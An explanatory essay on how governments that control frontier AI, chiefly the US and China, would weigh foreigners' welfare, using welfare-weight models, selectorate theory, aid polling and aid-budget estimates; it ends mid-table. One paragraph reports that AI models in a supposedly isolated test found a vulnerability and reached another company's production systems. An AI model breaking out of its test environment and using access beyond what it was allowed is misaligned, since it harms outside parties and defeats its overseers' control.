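# How governments that control AI would treat foreigners

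## What does it mean for a government to direct an AI, and how does that affect foreigners?

A small number of companies in the United States and China build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity* that the two countries have about ninety per cent of the computing power behind these systems. Both governments increasingly take part in decisions the companies might otherwise make alone about when to release a model, who may use it and what it may do. These governments answer, to differing degrees, to their own citizens, but their decisions about AI also affect people in other countries.

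If a *foreigner* is anyone who is not a citizen of the state in question, then about 96% of people are foreigners to the United States and about 83% are foreigners to China. Nearly four fifths of humanity are foreigners to both.

### The chain of instruction

A *principal* is a person or body whose instructions an AI system should follow and whose goals it should serve. If a hospital uses a model to write letters to patients, the hospital is a principal but the patient is not, even though the letter may matter more to the patient. A model can have several principals. Typically, the developer trains the model and sets limits that ordinary customers cannot remove, and the customer gives instructions within those limits.

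A government that directs an AI adds itself above the developer. In a democracy the chain then runs like this: citizens elect a government, the government binds the developer by law or contract, the developer trains and configures the model, and the model acts. (In China the first link is much weaker, though the ruling party still has reasons to care what Chinese citizens think.)

Instructions can fail at any step between voters and an AI. Voters can hardly influence rules they cannot read, and in October 2026 the Trump administration had still not published its framework for frontier models, as Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The government and a developer also disagreed publicly. Early in 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accept any lawful use of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow two uses, mass domestic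 surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that officials had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to force the company to drop its safeguards.

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which let it bar the company's products from defence work. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one, although a judge in California had ruled that the Pentagon acted illegally in using a different rule against the company. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that the model would not do work the Pentagon thought its contract covered. That fear makes sense only because the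 developer shapes the model, so a government depends on the developer's engineers even when it has a contract and has won in court.

Foreigners enter this chain only below the top, as the developer's customers, staff and investors. A developer that earns money abroad has a commercial incentive to keep them content, but a government can override that incentive without giving the developer another reason to treat foreigners well.

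### Degrees of state control

*State-directed AI* means AI whose use, access or goals a government decides, whether or not it owns the developer. *Nationalization* is narrower and means that a government takes ownership of an AI developer or runs the project itself. In a comment under *Soft nationalization*, an essay on how the US government might come to control AI labs, one of its writers concluded that owning frontier AI and controlling it are different things, and the events of 2026 support this.

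In July, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the US government a 5% stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). An ordinary shareholder with 5% receives a share of the profits but does not decide who may use the models. A month earlier, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Donald Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders were both open to partial government ownership. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed such a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

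Licensing can give a government far more control without any shares, since a developer then needs permission to release a model. The United States formally has no such system, and the June 2026 executive order on frontier models expressly disclaims one. But later that month OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, and in July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this is licensing in practice. Just Security, a legal publication, argued that a mandatory permit would require a statute and that the courts would quickly block one imposed without it. Both can be right, because a government does not need to issue permits while companies comply with its requests.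 OpenAI had also just seen what the government could do to Anthropic under an existing export statute.

An *export control* is a legal limit on supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals, so it deliberately treats people differently by nationality. Governments have applied export controls to chips and to model weights (a model's trained parameters). In June 2026 the US Commerce Department extended these controls to the use of models, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models.

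A procurement contract gives a government control over an AI as its buyer. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified work. The main clause, reproduced in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes" within stated limits. A contract like this governs how the department uses the system but doesn't determine what AI anyone else can get.

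Governments can also pay for a model. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which they trained largely with public resources. Anyone in the world may download and run it. So a publicly funded model can be open to foreigners, even though many countries fund *sovereign AI* mainly to avoid depending on foreign suppliers.

A single government project would go further than any of these. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a scenario in which the US government brings the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the work people do, into one project under its direct control. By monopolising the necessary computing resources, the government could in effect ban frontier training runs anywhere else without formally taking over the companies. This still counts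 as nationalization in the sense used here, because the government would run the project itself.

### The United States and China in late 2026

The United States has stopped well short of that. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* places it on a "soft-nationalization path", in which government control keeps increasing without a takeover. By the autumn the administration had finished a secret framework for frontier models and had shown that it would use export controls against an American company. Because the framework was secret, even close allies could not check whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which Conner listed among the open questions.

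China's government has firmer control over AI at home. It can veto which AI products its citizens use and what those products say, according to the James Madison Institute, an American think tank that cites Beijing as a warning to Washington. Chinese companies have been more generous with their technology abroad. Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all published open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run, and no government can recall the copies that foreigners already hold. But Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict future models if its calculations change. In July, Li described the American and Chinese governments as tightening their control over frontier models in *AI's new gatekeepers* (2026).

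### Four ways in which foreigners are affected

A government that directs an AI can change foreigners' access to it and their share of its gains. The government can also use the AI against them, or harm them without meaning to. A policy can be good for foreigners in one of these respects and bad for them in another.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national defence, because attackers now use these models to break into networks, and a country whose defenders lack equivalent models falls behind. Open-weight models reduce this problem but don't remove it. In July 2026, British and American government testers ran Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models with their system-level safeguards switched off.

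A person can have access to AI without sharing in the gains. A programmer in Kenya may pay for a model every month while the profits and the taxes on them go to the United States. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that a public financial stake is the best way to share the upside of AI, but a stake held by the US government would primarily benefit Americans. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) treats access and a share of the gains separately. Under its proposal, a coalition of democracies would build AGI together. Outside countries that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap but restricted access, the right to trade in AI products, a share of the equity, and a promise that nobody in the project would use AI to violate their sovereignty.

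That last promise concerns use against foreigners, in surveillance or war. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause to their contract against intentional domestic surveillance, but it covers only "U.S. persons and nationals". "U.S. persons" includes permanent residents as well as citizens. It generally excludes foreign students on temporary visas and nearly everyone abroad. The contract does give foreigners some protection, because it refers to directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose for handling private information. That requirement is much weaker than a ban. Anthropic, which fought the Pentagon in court, made the same distinction between Americans and foreigners. Amodei supported "lawful foreign intelligence" and objected to *domestic* mass surveillance, so the surveillance part of that dispute was about Americans.

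The limits on autonomous weapons probably protect foreigners more, because American weapons are most likely to be used against foreigners. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether they do. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* quotes Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, who counted civilians in conflict zones among the biggest losers and said that layers of opacity make it hard to understand what military AI does in war.

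A government's AI could harm foreigners without anyone intending it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during a test in an environment it believed was isolated, several of its models had found an unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. A government project could have a similar accident, and it could just as easily affect systems in another country. A government that wants to spare its own citizens a disaster will take precautions that also give foreigners some protection, but it has less reason to pay for precautions against harm that would fall only on them.

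### Welfare weight

How much a government counts foreigners can be written as a single number. The *welfare weight*, *w*, is how much a decision-maker counts a gain to a foreigner relative to the same gain in wellbeing to a citizen. The government then picks whichever option gives the highest total:

total = citizens' wellbeing + *w* × foreigners' wellbeing

A foreigner counts as much as a citizen when *w* = 1 and not at all when *w* = 0. The formula compares gains in wellbeing, not sums of money. If a hundred dollars does ten times as much good for a poor foreigner as for a citizen, a government that is indifferent about which of them gets it has a *w* of 0.1.

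Suppose a government controls a powerful AI and has three options. It can reserve the AI for citizens. It can let foreigners use spare capacity, which would leave citizens slightly worse off. Or it can run a large programme for the whole world, which would leave citizens considerably worse off. The numbers are invented units of wellbeing.

| Option | Citizens | Foreigners | Total at *w* = 1 | Total at *w* = 0.1 | Total at *w* = 0 |
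|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve for citizens | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | **100** |
| Share spare capacity | 98 | 60 | 158 | **104** | 98 |
| Worldwide programme | 70 | 250 | **320** | 95 | 70 |

Each weight leads to a different choice. In general, helping is worthwhile when *w* is larger than citizens' loss divided by foreigners' gain. If the government shares spare capacity, citizens lose 2 units and foreigners gain 60, so it starts to share once *w* passes about 0.03. It prefers the worldwide programme only once *w* passes about 0.15.

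A government that gives foreigners a low weight can still do them a lot of good when helping them takes little from citizens. If publishing an AI-designed treatment would leave citizens 1 unit worse off and foreigners 1,000 units better off, a government with a *w* of 0.01 will publish it. Sharing finished discoveries often takes little from citizens, because copying them costs almost nothing. Running a frontier model for foreigners takes more, since it uses computing power that citizens could have used.

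The number of foreigners per citizen matters too. If a treatment did every person on Earth the same amount of good, an American government with a *w* of 0.1 would value the total gain to foreigners at 2.4 times the gain to its citizens, because there are 24 foreigners for each American. A Chinese government with the same *w* would value it at about half the gain to its citizens.

A government with a *w* of zero neglects foreigners. It will give up nothing to help or hurt them. A hostile government has a negative *w*, which means it counts a foreigner's loss as a gain in itself. Suppose a fourth option leaves citizens with 99 units and foreigners with −50. A neglectful government rejects it because citizens would get 100 if the AI were reserved for them. A hostile government with a *w* of −0.1 scores the option at 104 and prefers it. Neglect is still dangerous to foreigners when harming them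 benefits citizens. If the option gave citizens 101 units instead of 99, the neglectful government would accept it, even though foreigners would lose 50 units for citizens to gain 1. A government with a *w* of 0.1 would refuse.

A single *w* is a simplification, because governments treat allies and rivals differently. An observer also cannot infer *w* directly from a policy. A government that denies chips to a rival may bear that country's people no ill will but believe that the ban makes its own citizens safer, in which case the ban should be counted as a benefit to citizens. A government with a *w* of zero will still share its AI if it expects enough trade or influence in return.

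## Why would a government that answers to its own voters count foreigners at all?

Political scientists use selectorate theory to explain how leaders stay in power. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes two groups. The *selectorate* is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a democracy, the selectorate is roughly the electorate, and the winning coalition is however many voters it takes to win. In a one-party state, millions of people may have a nominal say while a few thousand officials and officers decide.

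A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as contracts and well-paid posts, or with public goods that benefit everyone in the country. Private goods become less effective as the number of supporters the leader needs grows. A billion dollars split among 1,000 generals is a million dollars each, but split among 50 million voters it is only $20 each. The leader would probably win more votes by spending the billion on clean water, which would also benefit citizens who voted for the other side.

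Foreigners get no such side benefit from most public goods, because they live somewhere else. They are also outside the selectorate, so a leader loses nothing by ignoring them. In this theory, foreigners' welfare therefore has a default weight of zero, which means neglect rather than hostility. But leaders have to give their coalition what it wants, and that might include a vaccination campaign in Malawi or an air base in Djibouti.

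### Aid as a purchase

The air base is the easier case to explain. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2007), in *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions*, model aid as a trade between two leaders who both want to keep their jobs. The donor pays, and the recipient changes a policy in the donor's favour. Let *V* be what the concession is worth to the donor's coalition, *A* the cost of the aid, and *C* what the recipient's leader needs in order to keep his own coalition content after an unpopular concession. If the recipient's leader can use every dollar the donor spends, a deal is possible when some amount of aid satisfies

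*C* < *A* < *V*

Suppose the base is worth $300 million a year to the donor's coalition, but the loss of land and the risk that the base draws the recipient into a war do the equivalent of $50 of harm a year to each of the recipient's 20 million citizens. The total harm is $1 billion a year.

If the recipient is a dictator who depends on 1,000 people, and each of them wants $20,000 to put up with the base, *C* is only $20 million. Any payment between $20 million and $300 million works. If the leaders settle on $100 million, the donor's coalition gains $200 million and the dictator has $80 million left after compensating the 1,000 supporters. The other citizens live with the base but get none of the money. If the recipient is instead a democracy whose leader must compensate 10 million voters at $50 each, *C* is $500 million, which is more than the donor would pay, so no payment works.

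The example simplifies the model, in which a democratic leader would compensate people mostly with public services, but it shows how Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2009), in *A Political Economy of Aid*, could conclude that aid benefits both leaders and harms the recipient's citizens but not the donor's. That conclusion holds only if the concession is bad for the recipient's citizens, and some concessions hardly affect them. US law since 1985 has required the State Department to identify important United Nations votes and has tied aid to how countries vote, as Carter and Stone (2014) describe in *Democracy and Multilateralism*. If a poor country sells a vote on a matter it doesn't care about and spends the money on a hospital, its citizens gain, even though the donor gave their welfare no weight.

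Access to AI would be a good way to pay for such deals. Once a model exists, access to it may be worth far more to the recipient than it costs the donor to supply. If each dollar the donor spends is worth *k* dollars to the recipient's leader, a deal is possible whenever *C*/*k* is below *V*. With *k* = 20, the democracy in the example would accept access that cost the donor just over $25 million, so the deal that failed with cash would go through. Its voters might even be better off, because a leader can give ten million people access to a good AI tutor or doctor. A dictator could use the same model to watch his opponents. The donor can also cut off a model that runs in its own data centres, whereas it can't take back money the recipient has spent, so the recipient would have to keep delivering the concession.

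### Altruism, spillovers, bargaining power and lobbies

A government might also help foreigners because its voters care about them. Voters are more likely to support this help when it takes less from them. In the earlier example, sharing spare AI capacity takes 2 units of wellbeing from citizens and gives foreigners 60. Voters with a welfare weight of 0.02 would refuse, but they would agree if better hardware halved the loss to citizens. Advanced AI could also make citizens much richer, which would make giving easier. Foreigners would benefit less from this if AI first put many voters out of work. Britons who are content to see aid fall often want the money spent at home, according to More in Common's *What the Public Thinks*, and unemployed voters would have more reason to want that.

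Trouble abroad can also spread to the voters' own country. Two thirds of Americans told KFF (2025), a health policy research organisation, that spending on health in developing countries helps protect Americans from infectious diseases. In More in Common's *Public's priorities for aid post-cuts*, voters in Wolverhampton defended vaccination programmes partly by saying that vaccination abroad keeps disease out of Britain. This motive is narrow, because it gives voters a reason to fund vaccines against contagious diseases but not insulin. Reducing immigration seems to be a weaker motive, at least among American voters. In YouGov's *Foreign Aid poll results* (2025), 27% thought that aid increases immigration to the United States and only 18% thought that it reduces it.

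AI could weaken the disease motive, because a rich country that can design and produce a vaccine within weeks of an outbreak can protect its own citizens without stopping the outbreak at its source. But AI also gives people abroad new ways to do harm, through cyberattacks or engineered pathogens, so a government has more reason to care what happens in other countries. It could respond by sharing defensive tools with foreigners or by denying them capable models. A government that gives zero weight to foreigners' welfare will do whichever makes its own citizens safer.

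Foreigners have bargaining power when they can withhold something a government wants, such as labour, minerals or a large market. If AI and robots do most work, foreign labour will lose much of its value, and a country that mainly exports garments sewn by low-paid workers will have little to offer. Countries that supply the AI industry are in a better position for now. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. So AI may well increase the bargaining power of a few countries, but hardly any of the world's poorest people live in them.

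Some citizens also have their own reasons to speak up for foreigners. American farmers sell grain to food-aid programmes, immigrants who have become citizens vote with relatives abroad in mind, and the chip designer Nvidia has lobbied against limits on its sales to China. An AI developer with foreign customers has a similar reason to lobby for them. If the government nationalized the developer, those customers could lose their main ally in the capital, because a ministry would need their subscriptions less. AI does not obviously change the influence of diasporas while elections still matter, but diasporas help particular countries rather than foreigners in general. Public sympathy also varies by country. In the YouGov poll, 51% of Americans supported aid to Ukraine, 39% to Ethiopia and 18% to Afghanistan.

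### What voters say they want

Altruism is the only one of these motives that could give weight to foreigners who have nothing to trade and pose no threat, so it matters how altruistic voters are. Polls about aid are hard to interpret because most people misjudge how much aid there is. *Budgetary Illusions* (Goldberg and Woodworth 2026) shows that for decades Americans have guessed that foreign aid takes 20% to 25% of the federal budget. The true share is about 1% or less. When pollsters asked what the share ought to be, a typical answer was about 10%. Someone who believes that aid takes 25% and would prefer 10% is asking for a cut, and Americans overestimate most parts of the budget, so this answer doesn't show that they want ten times as much aid.

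Many Americans who think their country spends too much on foreign aid change their minds when they learn how much it spends. KFF polled 1,322 American adults in February 2025, while the Trump administration was dismantling the US Agency for International Development (USAID). At first, 58% said the country had been spending too much on aid. After hearing that aid was about 1% of the budget, 34% said so. Only 13% wanted to end aid entirely. In June 2026, the Rockefeller Foundation found that support rose from 54% to 70% when it told voters what aid had cost and what it had achieved, according to Citizen Digital's *A year after USAID shutdown, Americans still back foreign development aid*. However, telling voters about aid's achievements is more like campaigning for it than correcting a mistaken belief.

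Many voters object to foreign aid for reasons other than the size of the budget. Goldberg and Woodworth studied people who said that the United States spends too much on aid and then heard the true figure. In 2000, Republicans and Democrats in this group were about equally likely to keep their view. By 2025, 62% of the Republicans kept it, compared with 34% of the Democrats.

*Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) surveyed 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom in 2023 about a Global Climate Scheme, a much more ambitious policy than aid. The scheme would cap the world's carbon emissions, sell permits to polluting companies and pay the proceeds in equal amounts to every adult on Earth. People in rich countries would lose money on average. The survey explained this, including the sums involved,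 and tested whether respondents had understood. Support was 54% among Americans and 76% among Europeans.

Respondents might have said yes to look good, so the researchers also ran a list experiment. They asked some people how many policies on a short list they supported, and asked others the same about a list that also contained the scheme. The difference between the average counts gave an estimate of support for the scheme without anyone having to admit a view on it, and this estimate was about the same as the result of the direct question. Among Europeans, 69% were also willing to sign a petition whose result would go to their head of government or state, seven points fewer than had supported the scheme when asked directly. But support was 11 points lower among Americans who first read six arguments against the scheme and three in favour.

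These answers are probably sincere, but they are only partly about helping foreigners. When people gave their opinion of the scheme in their own words, about a quarter mentioned the environment and only about a tenth mentioned poverty. The study's question about foreign aid measures support for helping foreigners more directly. After learning what their country actually spent, 62% wanted to increase aid, but only 17% wanted to do so unconditionally. The others set conditions, most often that the money should reach people in need, and about half of them wanted other rich countries to give more as well. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) also reports support for collective giving, with 73.5% of people in OECD countries, most of which are rich, backing a policy for rich countries to contribute 0.5% of their GDP.

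Support for helping foreigners also depends on whose money is used. Leaving out people who were indifferent, 69% of Americans and 84% of Europeans in the five-country study supported a global tax on millionaires to fund poor countries. *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (Fabre, 2025) reports a survey of 12,001 people in eleven countries, in which only 41% agreed that their own taxes should go towards solving global problems, while 28% disagreed. Voters probably see the profits of AI companies as more like a millionaire's money than their own. If so, a levy on those profits to benefit foreigners might be more popular than ordinary aid. That advantage could disappear if voters started to think of the profits as national property, which government ownership of an AI company would encourage them to do.

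Fabre also asked people how they would divide the revenue of a global wealth tax among five uses, one of which was education, healthcare and renewable energy in low-income countries. On average they gave that use 17.5%, a little less than an equal share. The tax would raise $514 billion in the United States, and 17.5% of that is about $90 billion, more than the country's foreign aid budget, including military aid. But a voter who counted everyone equally would have given much more, since the same money does far more good in very poor countries. The answers suggest a welfare weight well above zero and well below one.

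### Support for aid and support for cutting it

When governments cut aid in 2025 and 2026, many of the same voters accepted the cuts. In February 2025 the British government decided to pay for more defence spending by cutting aid. YouGov's *Britons support cutting overseas aid to increase defence spending* found that 65% supported the decision, including 61% of Labour voters, and 20% opposed it. Yet More in Common found later that year that slightly more Britons supported providing international aid (39%) than opposed it (35%). These results are consistent if people mildly favour aid but rank it below most other spending. Child vaccination had more support than aid in general. When asked about the vaccine programme Gavi, 61% of voters thought the government shouldn't cut its funding, as did 46% of those who backed Reform UK, the party most sceptical of aid.

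German support for foreign aid was falling before the American cuts. *Falling public support for development cooperation in Germany* (Schneider, Gödderz and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of Germans who wanted to maintain or increase spending fell from 68% in January 2022 to 54% in January 2025. *German aid attitudes in the wake of the USAID shutdown* (Schneider, Bayram and colleagues) found that most Germans disapproved when the United States froze its aid, but a large majority wanted no change in Germany's own aid, even to replace what foreigners had lost.

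In France, aid policy has gone against public opinion. Focus 2030's *A majority of French people support an increase in development aid* (2025) reports that 56% wanted to maintain or increase aid to the poorest countries. The finance bill for 2026 cut aid by €803 million, the fifth cut in less than two years.

### Why a majority can fail to move policy

A government can ignore a majority that isn't paying attention. Before telling people what his survey was about, Fabre asked some of them for their main concerns, some for their wishes, and others for a neglected issue or the greatest injustice. Money and the cost of living dominated the concerns and wishes. Global inequality hardly came up except as an injustice, and even there it appeared in only about 3% of answers. More in Common found that three quarters of Britons had no strong view on aid. Hudson (2025), who has studied British attitudes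 to aid for years, writes in *What does the UK public really think about aid?* that people are compassionate when the subject comes up but "until you speak with them – they won't care", because they are busy with supermarket prices and potholes.

Fabre has some evidence that policies towards poor countries nevertheless affect how people vote. In nine of the eleven countries, he showed people pairs of invented election programmes with randomly chosen policies and asked which candidate they would vote for. A promise to cut development aid made a programme 4 percentage points less likely to win, and an international tax on millionaires that partly funded poor countries made it 4 points more likely to win. The average policy changed a programme's chance of winning by about 6 points. Fabre concludes that global redistribution may affect votes about as much as issues prominent in national debates.

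The experiment probably overstates the electoral danger of cutting aid, because it tells every participant about the cut. Voters who don't know about a cut can hardly punish the government for it. In April 2026, more than a year after the Trump administration began to shut down USAID, KFF (2026) found that 36% of Americans didn't know enough to say whether the administration had cut aid.

Politicians may also misjudge the public. Devex's *Foreign aid is an easy political target* reports that Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, has called foreign aid "the least popular thing government spends money on". Even when Fabre paid people for accurate guesses about support for the Global Climate Scheme in their own country, the typical guess was 16 points too low. If politicians make the same mistake, they will expect voters to punish generosity when voters would not. But Fabre notes that people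 also underestimate support for climate policy and for taxes on the rich, yet politicians still debate both all the time. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch suggest another explanation, that the wealthy people who would pay for much of the redistribution have disproportionate influence over policy.

Voters' inattention also allows a government to be more generous than they are. By Hudson's figures, British support for aid spending was 43% in 2013 and 45% in June 2025. Between those dates, Parliament set a legal target of spending 0.7% of national income on aid, and a later government abandoned that level. Public opinion had barely changed, but the consensus among politicians had broken down. Decisions about who gets access to AI are even harder for voters to follow than an aid budget, particularly when the rules are secret, as they are in the United States. How much foreigners count in those decisions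 will probably depend more on a few officials and the people who lobby them than on majority opinion.

### Governments that do not face free elections

A ruler with a small winning coalition has even less need to act on the public's altruism. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model of aid deals, leaders with large coalitions are more likely to give aid. Yet China and the Gulf monarchies have given foreigners a great deal of money. Part of the explanation is that they were buying policy concessions. China refuses diplomatic relations with any government that recognises Taiwan, and governments that switch to Beijing have often received Chinese loans and building projects. This fits the model well, since isolating Taiwan matters a lot to the Chinese leadership and most small countries lose little by recognising Beijing.

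A ruler with large oil revenues and few people to satisfy, as in the Gulf states, has money left over to spend as he likes. In 2013 the United Arab Emirates gave more than 1% of its national income in aid, well above what most democracies give. Some of this aid bought influence, but some may reflect the rulers' religious or personal commitments. The weight such a government places on foreigners' welfare is close to the weight the ruler personally places on it. That weight can be high, but his successor can set it to zero without persuading anyone.

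Saudi residents were the most supportive of the eleven publics in Fabre's survey, with 85% accepting the Global Climate Scheme, compared with 49% of Americans. Saudi citizens were slightly more supportive than foreigners, so the result isn't due to the foreign workers who make up half of the country's adults. Fabre suggests that the Islamic duty of almsgiving may partly explain it. Russians were much less generous, and their median answer was 5% when asked what share of a global wealth tax should go to sustainable development in low-income countries. People may be careful about what they tell a pollster under an authoritarian government, and in Russia the survey company made Fabre cut or reword some questions. Even sincere answers would have little effect there, since the public can't vote the government out.

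Advanced AI could make democracies more like these states. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to provide fewer public goods, because the oil takes little labour from citizens and lets governments pay their supporters without a productive population to tax. A government that got most of its revenue from AI and replaced many of its soldiers and civil servants with it would also depend on fewer people. Its citizens would lose some of the power that makes it serve them. It might treat foreigners and citizens more equally, but only because it cared less about its citizens.

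## How much weight do government budgets and rules give to foreigners?

Budgets and regulations are better evidence of what governments do than polls, which record what voters say about helping foreigners. Economists have used aid budgets to estimate the welfare weight, *w*, that a government seems to give foreigners. Regulations are more direct evidence, because officials sometimes have to write down whose losses they will count.

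### What refusing to give one more dollar implies

Suppose wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so that every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to income. An extra dollar would do 100 times as much good for a foreigner living on $600 a year as for a citizen living on $60,000.

If a government moves a dollar from the citizen to the foreigner, some of it may disappear on the way through corruption or administration. By the government's own standards, the transfer is worthwhile only if

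*w* × (1 − share wasted) > 1/100

A government that declines to give one more dollar acts as if the left-hand side were below 1/100. Its *w* is then below 0.01 if it expects no waste, or below 0.02 if it expects half the money to disappear.

These are upper limits, and they are low mainly because the income gap is so large. In money terms, the refusal means only that the government would rather keep a dollar for a citizen than let what is left of it reach a foreigner. It might still spend a dollar to give foreigners fifty dollars' worth of medicine.

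### The weights implied by the US aid budget

*Why World Redistribution Fails* (Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki, 2002) made a similar calculation with a model of almost the whole world. Taxes discourage work, so even a government that cared equally about everyone would not make incomes fully equal. The paper examined whether this disincentive could explain why rich countries give so little to poor ones.

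The model covers 118 countries, with about 93% of the world's population, and its simulated incomes are fitted to real data on average income and inequality. In the first simulation, each country sets a flat income tax and pays an equal grant to all its own people. It chooses the tax rate that is best for them, giving priority to the worse-off and taking into account that people will work less. The average rate is 41%.

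These national taxes barely affect world inequality. The world's Gini coefficient of consumption, which is 0 if everyone consumes the same amount and 1 if one person consumes everything, is 0.69. Without any taxes it would be 0.695. Most of the world's inequality is between countries, and no country contains both the world's richest people and its poorest.

In the second simulation, a planner who counts everyone equally sets one income tax for the whole world. The rate is 62% and everyone receives $3,112 a year, which was more than the national income per person of 73 countries. The Gini coefficient falls to 0.25. The average amount people work falls by more than half, mostly because people in poor countries work much less, and citizens of the 25 richest countries are worse off. But average welfare still rises, so the fact that redistribution discourages work can't explain why countries redistribute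 so little to each other.

Under this tax, the United States would send abroad $16,432 per American each year. In 1998 it gave $33 per American in official development assistance (ODA), or 0.10% of its national income. That share has changed since, but it has never come close to the simulated level.

The last step works backwards from what the United States gave. Let λ be the amount by which welfare in a country rises when its government has one more dollar to spend. A donor that is doing the best it can by its own standards will give until

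λ(donor) = *w* × (1 − share wasted) × λ(recipient)

because a dollar then does equally valuable work in either country. The model supplies both values of λ, so dividing one by the other, with an adjustment for local prices, gives *w* × (1 − share wasted). For the average foreigner, the result is 16% of the weight of an American. It is 0.82 for France, 0.08 for Poland, 0.0035 for India and 0.0005, or 1/2000, for Ethiopia. The average is as high as 16% only because of rich countries like France.

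The calculation cannot separate low concern from expected waste. Kopczuk and colleagues illustrate the two explanations with the 2002 tour of Africa by the singer Bono, who blamed rich countries for giving too little, and the US Treasury secretary Paul O'Neill, who blamed waste and corruption for the failure of aid. A result of 1/2000 could mean that the government expects every dollar to arrive and barely cares about Ethiopians, or that it cares about them as much as Americans but expects only one dollar in 2,000 to arrive. If it expects 5% of the money to arrive, the weight is 1/100.

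A government that controls AI could help foreigners with much less waste, for example by using a model to give medical advice directly to patients by phone instead of sending a grant through several ministries. It would then help more if waste had been holding it back, but would hardly change its behaviour if it had been indifferent to foreigners.

### Problems with reading a weight from a budget

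The results depend heavily on how much priority the model gives to the worse-off. Kopczuk and colleagues (2005) tried three settings.

| Implied US weight on | Mild priority to the worse-off | Central case | Strong priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average foreigner | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| A Pole | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.013 |
| An Indian | 0.024 | 0.0035 | 0.0001 |

The weight on an Indian changes by a factor of more than 200. The 2002 text gives a much narrower range for India, from 0.32 to 0.19, but those figures describe a world that already has the global tax. The model also assumes that aid can't be aimed at the poorest people in a country. If it could, the implied weights would be even lower. And it leaves out any effect of aid on economic growth, which could change the results.

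The formula gives lower weights for poorer countries almost automatically, because a dollar would do more good there and the donor still keeps it. A low figure for Ethiopia therefore isn't evidence of a particular prejudice against Ethiopians. For the same reason, the method hardly distinguishes generous donors from stingy ones. If the government in the first example gave every poor foreigner $30 a year, their income would rise from $600 to $630, and the upper limit on the weight it gives them would rise only from 1/100 to about 1/95.

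Several rich governments could help the same people, so each may hold back in the hope that the others will pay. If a government expects other donors to give 50 cents less for every dollar it gives, only half of its dollar is extra help. Its *w* could then be twice as high as its refusal suggests, just as if half the money were wasted. An agreement between donors has the opposite effect. If ten governments each promise a dollar on condition that the others do too, each pays one dollar and the foreigners get ten. A government with a *w* of 0.005 would refuse to give alone but would sign the agreement. In Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch's five-country survey, many respondents also made increasing aid conditional on other countries doing the same.

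Part of the low weight on foreigners may come from a general reluctance to redistribute. A government that declines to take one more dollar from a citizen with an income of $600,000 a year and give it to a citizen with $6,000 acts as if the poorer citizen had a weight below 1/100, leaving aside the effect on work. Most people would attribute this to a belief that people are entitled to what they earn, or to the political influence of the rich. Kopczuk and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every country already redistributes optimally at home. If that assumption is wrong, some of what looks like indifference to foreigners is reluctance to redistribute to anyone.

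Governments also help foreigners in ways that do not appear in an aid budget. An Ethiopian nurse with an American work visa may send her family more than any aid programme would have given them, and foreign doctors use medical research that American taxpayers paid for. This help doesn't change what refusing to give the next dollar of aid implies about the weight a government gives to foreigners, but it makes the aid budget a poor guide to how much foreigners gain from that government overall. The aid budget also leaves out the harm governments do to foreigners through tariffs or pollution.

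### Whose damage counts in the social cost of carbon

US agencies have had to put a price on one kind of harm to foreigners, the damage from carbon emissions. The *social cost of carbon* is an estimate, in dollars, of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. When an agency considers a limit on emissions, it can multiply this figure by the tonnes avoided and compare the result with the cost to industry. Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from a power station in Ohio also harms farmers in Bangladesh, and the agency has to decide whether to include that harm in its estimate.

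The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) describes how the weight given to foreigners has changed with each president. The discount rate in the table is the annual percentage by which economists reduce the value of future damage, so a higher rate makes the social cost figure smaller.

| Administration | Damage counted | Dollars per tonne | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
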